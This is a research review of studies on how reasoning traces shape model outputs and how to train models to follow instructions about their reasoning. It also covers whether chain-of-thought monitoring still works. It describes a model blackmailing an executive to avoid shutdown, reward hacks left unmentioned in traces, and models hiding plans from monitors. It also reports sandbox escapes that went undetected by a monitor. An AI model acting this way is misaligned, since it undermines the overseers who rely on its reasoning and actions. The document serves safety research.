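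Other experiments found that the reasoning text strongly affected what the model did. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in a grid world, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move, and then made it choose a move immediately.

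When the borrowed text came from about 90% of the way through the other trace, the model's preferred move matched the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs, where the prompt and reasoning agreed. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning switched its choice to the intended move in only 1% of cases.

Late in a trace, the text often names the chosen move, so the model may partly have been copying it. But the model also favored the borrowed reasoning's move at the early cut, about 10% of the way through, giving it an average probability of at least 0.6. That is high compared with ordinary traces, where the move the model eventually chose had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth, so these pairs may not be typical.

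Adding a single sentence could have a similar effect. The team inserted "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is", followed by the model's second choice. When the move the model would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, the inserted move always became its first choice. When the probability was at least 0.95, this happened 62.5% of the time. Inserting a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

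#### The fact and the plan

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested which part of a trace matters. Their agents had to archive every unlocked log file without touching any locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The same reasoning led to 45 and 41 moves when the file was unlocked. The prompt always included the history, but with the reasoning held fixed, the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

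The team then changed only the explicit statements about the file's lock in the agent's reasoning, for example from "locked" to "unlocked". This shifted the log-probability of the command that moves the locked file by 28% as much as the full swap did in Qwen3-8B, and by 23% as much in Qwen3.5-9B. In Qwen3-8B, the log-probability rose by 4.2, which makes the command about 67 times as likely. But it had averaged around −29, so the command remained extremely unlikely. Across both models and both versions of the history, the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in just one pair.

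One edited trace shows why. The edit changed the trace to list alpha.log as unlocked, but left "don't touch" beside the name and the conclusion that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent followed that conclusion and left alpha.log alone. The edit also missed some statements, such as those that called the file "it", so the 23% to 28% figure may understate the influence of the stated fact.

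Another test suggests that the plan matters more than the facts. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files. An accurate table of every file's lock and location reduced this to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%.

Swapping the reasoning made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B in another set of pairs, where the file's lock had changed once since the start and the agent had to work out its current state. Qwen3-8B still largely followed the swapped reasoning in these pairs.

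#### Deleting failed attempts

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) removed text from mathematics traces that had ended in a wrong answer. In long traces, a model often follows an approach for a while and then abandons it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where these failed branches began. The original model then continued eight times from just after a branch, from the same text with the branch deleted, and from the same text with a short summary replacing the branch. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

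| Model | Branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a branch that the model had already abandoned raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, because the branch's text still affected what the model tried next. Replacing the branch with a summary usually helped almost as much, so most of the harm seems to come from the failed attempt's length or detail. But the summary helped little for GPT-OSS-120B's first branch.

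The gains may be smaller for ordinary traces. Feng and colleagues chose traces that had ended badly, so the failed branches in those traces were more likely to be harmful. In a successful trace, a failed attempt may help by ruling out an approach.

### Why models correct some edits and follow others

These results may differ partly because the models had different opportunities to recover after the edit. Von Recum and colleagues let the model continue for as long as it needed, on problems that it had already solved. The question still contained all the necessary information, so a model that noticed the false rule about multiplying by 9 could start again from the question. Most of their edits also changed only one step and left the earlier correct work in place. Changes near the start left less of that work, which may be why they did more harm.

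The grid and log-file agents had to act immediately after reading the altered reasoning, so they had no chance to write "Wait" and check it against the prompt, which contradicted it. The full swap also changed the plan along with the facts, so nothing in the trace conflicted with the wrong action. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the stated fact, the agents usually followed the old plan, much as the models followed the surrounding work in the mathematics traces.

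Feng and colleagues' models could continue reasoning, but they often got the problems wrong. Starting again from the question was less likely to succeed, so the approaches already in the trace mattered more.

A model has even less to check an edit against when the question is a matter of preference. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of 50 lists, they chose an item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein for the list of scientists. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace that gave a reason to leave that item out. The models could continue reasoning, but no fact in the question could show that the sentence was wrong. The share of lists containing the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%.

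This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied these conditions within one task. The explanation implies that a model may depend on its trace in one task and hardly at all in another. A test on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to how much the trace matters on hard ones, especially as newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

### Influences that the model does not mention

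Hao and colleagues also asked each model why it had left the item out. They used two kinds of hint. The hostile hints told the model to avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. The plausible hints gave milder reasons, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of his name. The last column shows how often the model gave the hint as its reason.

| Model | Hint | Lists that still included the item, % | Hint given as the reason, % |
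|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hostile | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Hostile | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hostile | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9 | 14.2 |

The models' explanations usually contained an unrelated reason, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. Qwen3-235B was an exception for plausible hints, which appeared in its explanations 70.9% of the time. Hostile hints appeared far less often.

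The last column covers every list, including those that still contained the item, for which the question made no sense. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible hints. If all its mentions of the hint came from lists without the item, it mentioned the hint for about 63% of those lists, compared with 35% of all lists. The same correction raises its rate for hostile hints only to 7%, so the main finding for hostile hints holds.

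In this experiment, the hint that caused the answer was in the trace, but the model's later explanation left it out. A monitor that read the trace would have found the hint. Placing the hint in the prompt is a different test, because the trace may then omit it.

In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint affected the model's choice, the reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for R1. For troubling hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

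Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct results, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. The share of traces that mentioned the hint rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. They learned to do so over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces.

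Anthropic notes that its questions were not hard enough to require a reasoning trace, so the results may not apply to tasks that need one.

#### How an unmentioned hint affects the trace

A hint can influence a trace that never mentions it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Thought Branches* with 40 questions on which a hint made a 14-billion-parameter R1 model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model finish the reasoning after the first sentence of that trace, after the first two, and so on, 100 times from each point.

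The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, even though the prompt no longer contained the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces produced when the prompt included a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint affects which facts the model recalls and when it goes back to check, and each small choice influences the next.

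On this view, the written steps help produce the answer but leave out why the model chose them. This omission is harder for a monitor to detect than a false statement, because each sentence may look reasonable.

The team found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The résumés were identical except for the applicant's name, which suggested a race and gender, and the traces almost never mentioned either. Even so, the kinds of sentences in the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names typical of Black women and of white men. That figure is a statistical estimate, and the link was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

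### Text that the model would not have written

Many of these experiments share the weakness that a model's reaction to an inserted sentence it would never have written may be weak evidence of how it treats its own sentences. The models in von Recum and colleagues' study often responded to inserted text as though it were out of place, and they might be less likely to question their own mistakes. Feng and colleagues instead deleted failed branches that the models had written themselves, and those branches did affect later reasoning.

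Truncation avoids part of the problem because everything left in the trace is the model's own. *LIFT* (2025) uses it for this reason, as a check that doesn't depend on edited steps. For step $i$ of a trace $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that answers question $q$ with $a$, the score is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.3 after the first two steps, the third step's score is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.1. If the probability was already 0.85 after two steps, the score is about 0.06. The score for step $i$ also includes the effect of every later step, so it does not isolate that step's contribution.

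#### Resampling from the model

Macar and colleagues propose resampling. To test the effect of doubt, for instance, they return to a point in the trace, let the model write many possible next sentences, and keep those that express doubt. Each sentence they keep has the intended meaning and is one the model could have written there.

They compared resampling with ordinary insertion in a fictional scenario. An AI assistant at a company learns from emails that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as ones about ethics, consequences or other options. When the sentences were handwritten, came from another model, or came from the same model in a different context, the rate of blackmail changed little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated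 blackmail. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, gave similar results.

The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few words 64.7% of the time, and resampled ones 67.4%. So the models often reacted to a handwritten sentence at first but later returned to blackmail. The resampled sentences may also have been more specific. A model that has just read the emails might suggest writing to a particular colleague, while a handwritten sentence only mentions considering alternatives. If so, part of the difference comes from the sentences' content rather than their source.

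Text that the model would not have written at that point can still change its output considerably, as the borrowed reasoning in the grid world and the hints about Einstein both did. Both also named a move or omission directly, whereas a sentence expressing doubt doesn't specify what to do.

#### Ideas that come back after deletion

Deleting a sentence has its own difficulty, because the model may write the same idea again later. An experimenter who sees no change in the answer might then wrongly conclude that the idea was unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the whole trace. They call the number of attempts needed its resilience. They then measure its importance as

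$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid \text{idea absent})\,\|\,p(A \mid \text{sentence present})\big),$$

where $A$ is the kind of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The value is 0 if removing the idea makes no difference. With only two outcomes, a fall in blackmail from 90% to 60% would give 0.31, and a fall from 90% to 88% would give 0.002.

The team applied this to 20 blackmail traces from each of four models. Sentences that stated a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the executive about his affair, mattered more. In the log-file task too, the plan had influenced the action more than the fact it was supposed to be based on.

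A reader of these traces would probably have taken the sentence about survival as the reason for the blackmail. The experiment suggests that the written sentence had little effect on the blackmail, but it does not rule out a survival motive. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal activity may differ from what it writes. An unwritten motive could affect which plan the model forms, just as the unmentioned hints affected which steps it wrote.

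Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The team used 100 continuations for each sentence, so the method is better suited to studying a few traces afterwards than to monitoring a model as it works. It cannot test sentences that the model would almost never write, including many that a developer might want to insert.

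## Training a model on small corrections to its own reasoning

A developer can also ask a model in the prompt to reason in a particular way. Reasoning models usually don't follow such requests in their reasoning, even when they follow the same requests in their answers. In November 2026, Yakovleva and colleagues largely fixed this for simple instructions by training a model on a few corrected words per trace. Safety researchers disagree about whether developers should want models to follow instructions about their reasoning.

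### Obedient answers, disobedient reasoning

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each question came with one instruction about the reasoning: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capitals, or avoid commas. Software checked whether each trace followed its instruction.

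For comparison, the team asked the models to write out their reasoning in the visible response and applied the same instructions there, so both conditions tested the same kind of text in different places.

| Model and instructions | Compliance in the trace, % | Compliance in the response, % |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, all instructions | 15.6 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, all instructions | 25.0 | 78.7 |
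| GPT-OSS-120B, JSON only | 0 | 75 |

In one test, DeepSeek-R1 was told to use fewer than five words when reasoning about 10 + 5. It began its trace with "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which broke the limit, and then gave the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever wrote its trace in JSON or all capitals when told to.

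Models complied less on harder questions. Across the five datasets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78, though five points are very few for a correlation. Telling a model that it had failed and letting it try again raised compliance by about 17 percentage points on average, partly because models reasoned less on the second attempt and so met the word limit.

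In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a larger test called CoT-Control. Its more than 13,000 tasks combine problems from five benchmarks with instructions such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters, or adding a given word to every sentence. Thirteen models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking an instruction but kept breaking it, so they had understood the instructions.

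Larger models complied somewhat more often, but models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

### The first word of the trace

Part of the explanation is that reasoning models nearly always open their traces in the same way, as Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. Without any instruction about its reasoning, Qwen3-32B gives the token "Okay" a probability of 99.89% at the start of the trace. The probability is still 99.40% with an instruction, such as to write in Spanish or in capitals, so a trace that should be in capitals almost always breaks the instruction at its first word.

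On four tasks where software can check every token, the instruction made compliant openings more likely, but their combined probability still averaged less than 0.25%.

To test whether the opening matters, the team barred the models from starting a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" and let them write the rest freely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's average compliance rose from 0.078 to 0.254, while OLMo-3.1-32B, which had started at 0.029, reached 0.225. When the prompt also contained an example of a compliant trace, the scores reached 0.490 and 0.374. So the models can follow many of these instructions when they are kept from opening with those words, though they still fail more than half the time.

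Starting the trace with a few compliant tokens helped a lot with instructions to add something or change the style, but comparatively little with instructions to leave out a specified word. A compliant opening gives the model a style to continue, but the model still has to avoid the specified word throughout.

### Correcting a trace and training on the corrections

Kwon and colleagues had already tried ordinary fine-tuning on rewritten traces. With 238 examples, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. More training on a larger set raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%.

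Yakovleva and colleagues instead let the model write most of its own training text and had an editor correct each violation with the shortest possible edit.

In the main example, the model should reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts its trace in English, so the editor replaces the first token with a Chinese one. The model continues, and the editor makes further replacements until it keeps reasoning in Chinese, but it then writes the answer in Chinese too. A last edit changes the start of the answer to English, and the whole response complies.

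The finished text is mostly the model's own, with a few replacements that average less than two tokens each. The training loss covers only the replacements:

$$\ell_{\text{edit}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim D_{\text{fail}}^{\pi}}\big[-\log \pi(y_k^{*} \mid s_k)\big].$$

Here $s_k$ is the prompt and all the text before the $k$th violation, $y_k^{*}$ is the editor's replacement, and $\pi(y_k^{*} \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the model writes that replacement after $s_k$. $D_{\text{fail}}^{\pi}$ is the distribution of places where the model fails. If the model gives the right Chinese token a probability of 0.002, the loss is 6.2, and it falls to 0.1 once training has raised that probability to 0.9.

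Training a model to imitate the whole edited trace spreads the training signal over every token. If a trace has 1,000 tokens and the edits cover five of them, the corrections make up 0.5% of the targets. Nearly all the others are tokens the model generated, so training on them teaches it little about the instruction.

The full training objective has a second term with equal weight. It penalises the trained model for departing from the original model's probabilities on the text that the model wrote between edits. This is meant to keep the rest of the model's reasoning much as it was.

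The offline version of the method edits one fixed set of traces from the original model. The online version keeps sampling new traces from the model as it learns, so the edits target the mistakes it still makes.

Scripts handled capitals, commas and word limits, and GPT-5 handled languages, disclaimers and faulty JSON. For word limits, the script ended the reasoning when the trace became too long and made the model continue if it had used less than a fifth of the limit, since a model could otherwise comply by hardly reasoning. The team discarded any trace that still broke its instruction after ten rounds of edits.

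### Results on familiar and unfamiliar instructions

The team compared five kinds of training on Qwen3-32B, the model whose openings Van Deventer and colleagues studied. GRPO rewarded each trace that followed its instruction. One imitation method used the same edited traces as the offline version, and the other used complete responses by GPT-5. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

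| Training | ReasonIF instructions | Same instructions, new prompts | New instructions | Right answers, ReasonIF questions | Right answers, IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 96 | 61 |
| Imitation of edited traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 97 | 61 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 92 | 97 | 63 | 94 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 80 | 30 | 91 | 60 |
| Edits, offline | 87 | 97 | 68 | 95 | 57 |
| Edits, online | 97 | 95 | 34 | 95 | 59 |

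Offline editing and imitation of the edited traces give the clearest comparison, because both used the same text. Compliance was 40% with imitation and 87% with offline editing, which limits the loss to the edits. The difference was largest for word limits, where imitation reached 7% and offline editing 99.9%. A trace that runs too long needs a correction at only one point, and imitation dilutes that correction by also training on hundreds of other tokens.

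GRPO learns nothing from a question on which every attempt fails. The model never reasoned in JSON before GRPO training, and it still never did afterwards. Compliance with the instruction to use capitals averaged 38%, but varied widely between runs. An editor can correct any failed attempt, even if the model has never succeeded.

Imitating GPT-5 worked nearly as well as online editing on the ReasonIF instructions, and much better on new ones. But it reduced accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, from 61% to 43%. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between GPT-5's reasoning style and Qwen's. Imitating Qwen's edited traces caused no such loss, which fits this explanation, but the team did not test the explanation separately.

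Offline editing lowered accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench by four points, or about 16 problems, and online editing lowered it by two. The team measured both kinds of accuracy without giving the model any instruction about its reasoning, so the figures show that it kept its ability to solve problems in its usual way, but not how well it solves them while reasoning in JSON or under a word limit.

The new instructions had an unfamiliar structure. The model had to mark a draft answer with tags, divide its reasoning into four labelled sections, or compare two approaches before choosing one. Offline editing reached 68% on these instructions, while online editing reached only 34%. The team suggests that online training came to focus on the remaining violations of the six familiar instructions, while the offline data still covered the full range of the original model's failures.

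Compliance with new instructions also depended on the penalty for departing from the original model. When the team removed this penalty, offline compliance with the familiar instructions fell by only two points, but compliance with new ones fell from 68% to 30%.

The team repeated the test on the ReasonIF instructions with Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Compliance rose from 8% to 96% with online editing and to 79% with offline editing. GRPO reached only 13%. Imitating GPT-5 gave 90%, more than offline editing on this model, but the team did not check how this affected Nemotron's mathematics.

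### A procedure that the model follows but performs badly

A trace without commas can still contain many mistakes, so Yakovleva and colleagues also taught Qwen3-32B a procedure that might improve its answers. The model had to draft a response, review the draft against the user's requirements, and revise the draft if it found a problem. The requirements were of three types from IFEval, including avoiding certain words and writing entirely in capitals.

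This time the editor, GPT-5.4, corrected the content of the reasoning as well as its form. It corrected any review that missed a forbidden word and any revision that left one in, and it made the final response match the corrected draft.

When asked to use the procedure, the trained model completed it in 92% of responses and the original model never did. The table shows the percentage of requirements that the final answers met. The original model's figures come from ordinary prompts without the procedure.

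| Requirements in the prompt | Original model | Trained, procedure not requested | Trained, procedure requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, of a type used in training | 85 | 89 | 96 |
| Several, of types used in training | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| One, of another type | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| Several, of other types | 90 | 89 | 88 |

The procedure helped with single requirements of the types used in training, where the total gain was 11 points with a margin of error of 8. It did not help with other types. These results come from a single training run.

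The model's reviews were the main weakness. Of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, the model flagged and revised only 18%. These revisions worked 62% of the time, so the procedure repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts. The model learned to write reviews in the right place much better than it learned to find mistakes. A developer who checked only whether a review was present would have greatly overestimated its value.

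Editing for correctness may need a reference to check against. Yakovleva and colleagues compare their method with Intervention Training, which aims at right answers. In Intervention Training, a model checks its failed attempt against a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and learns from a single corrected step. Their own method needs only an instruction and an editor that can recognise when the reasoning violates it.

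### Is obedient reasoning desirable?

In its title, OpenAI called the models' poor control over their reasoning good news. It argues that a model which knows a monitor reads its trace could evade the monitor by keeping incriminating plans out of the text, but would have to control what it writes while still reasoning. If a model cannot avoid a few keywords when a user asks it to, it probably cannot reliably hide a plan. OpenAI therefore treats compliance with such requests as an early warning and planned to report it for each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

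Yakovleva and colleagues see a model's inability to follow instructions about its reasoning as a defect. A model with this ability could lay out its steps for an auditor, avoid known shortcuts, or check an assumption before it answers. They hope this would make models more reliable and their reasoning easier to inspect.

Yakovleva and colleagues want a developer or user to control a model's reasoning, while OpenAI worries about a model controlling its reasoning for its own ends. Both could be right about the uses they have in mind, so their disagreement depends on whether learning to obey harmless instructions also makes a model better at hiding things.

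Van Deventer and colleagues found some evidence that adding or restyling text and leaving things out are separate abilities. They tested twelve models on six instructions to add something or change the style and two instructions to leave something out. Models that did well on one instruction tended to do well on the others in the same group. Between the groups, the average correlation was −0.29, so models that were good at writing in capitals were, if anything, slightly worse at omitting a word. The ability to add or restyle text also tended to go with *higher* monitorability, while the ability to omit things often went with lower monitorability.

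This is useful evidence for Yakovleva and colleagues, since most of the ReasonIF instructions concern style or additions. It also suggests that a single compliance score is a poor early warning. But the evidence covers only twelve models and two omission tasks, and a correlation between existing models does not show what happens when a developer trains one of them. Van Deventer and colleagues also cite a study by Haskins and colleagues in which some kinds of control predicted how much a model would hide after training on documents about monitoring. The ability to begin each sentence with a set phrase predicted this, but control over letter case did not.

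It is also doubtful that word limits affect only style, since a shorter trace leaves things out. Anwar and colleagues studied a model that had learned to keep its reasoning short and found that its traces had become harder to monitor.

Yakovleva and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to suppress reasoning that matters for safety. They reply that this person would have to write down the instruction and collect edits that demonstrate it, and that other people could inspect both. This reply applies to misuse by a developer whose records are open to inspection, but not to OpenAI's concern about a model that applies a learned skill without being told to. That concern is more serious because training with the offline version also improved control on instructions the training didn't cover. The team did not measure whether its models also became better at omitting information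 or harder for monitors to read.

The results also make low compliance less reassuring than OpenAI took it to be. Banning two opening words tripled Qwen3-32B's score, and a typical run of edit-based training took about ten hours on two computing nodes. The low scores in March 2026 therefore seem to result more from how developers happened to train their models than from any lasting limit on what models can do. OpenAI itself said it did not know why compliance was low or whether it would stay low. It also warned that grading a model's reasoning can make the traces less informative even when compliance is low.

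### Control and unwritten reasoning in newer models

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning reduced a model's control over its trace. But its November study of how training affects monitorability found, in newer models, that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase that control. The March result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, so the effect probably depends on what the reinforcement learning rewards.

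Some existing models may already have had much more control than OpenAI's range suggested. Cheng (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any current model's. Nobody noticed when Google released it because CoT-Control did not exist yet. If so, the 15.4% maximum holds only for the models OpenAI tested, which did not include the most controllable one available.

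Cheng also quotes a Google safety report on a small training run in which the reward process had access to the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, although nobody had instructed the model to omit them. In a comparable run without that access, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

The UK's AISI directly measured how well models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (ifeng Tech, 2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, recent models do this better than earlier ones but still struggle to keep it up in traces that run to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models omit content this way in ordinary use. But Van Deventer and colleagues linked this kind of control with lower monitorability, so the improvement is more worrying than better control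 of capitals or commas would be.

A model can also keep a plan out of its trace if it doesn't need to write the plan down. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI had tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most.

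OpenAI's November study found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and urges all the leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in their own models. Developers are unlikely to avoid the problem by keeping perplexity high, since lowering it is a central aim of the initial training.

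Some changes to a model's design have a similar effect. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Each extra pass allows a longer chain of calculation that never appears in the trace.

Unwritten reasoning also limits what edits can achieve, since an editor can correct only what the model writes. None of the tests of edit-based training measured how much the model's answers depended on the corrected reasoning.

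If traces become less informative, monitors will have to rely more on a model's actions, and AISI's results for that kind of monitoring are not encouraging. In one test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

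*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report on these tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.
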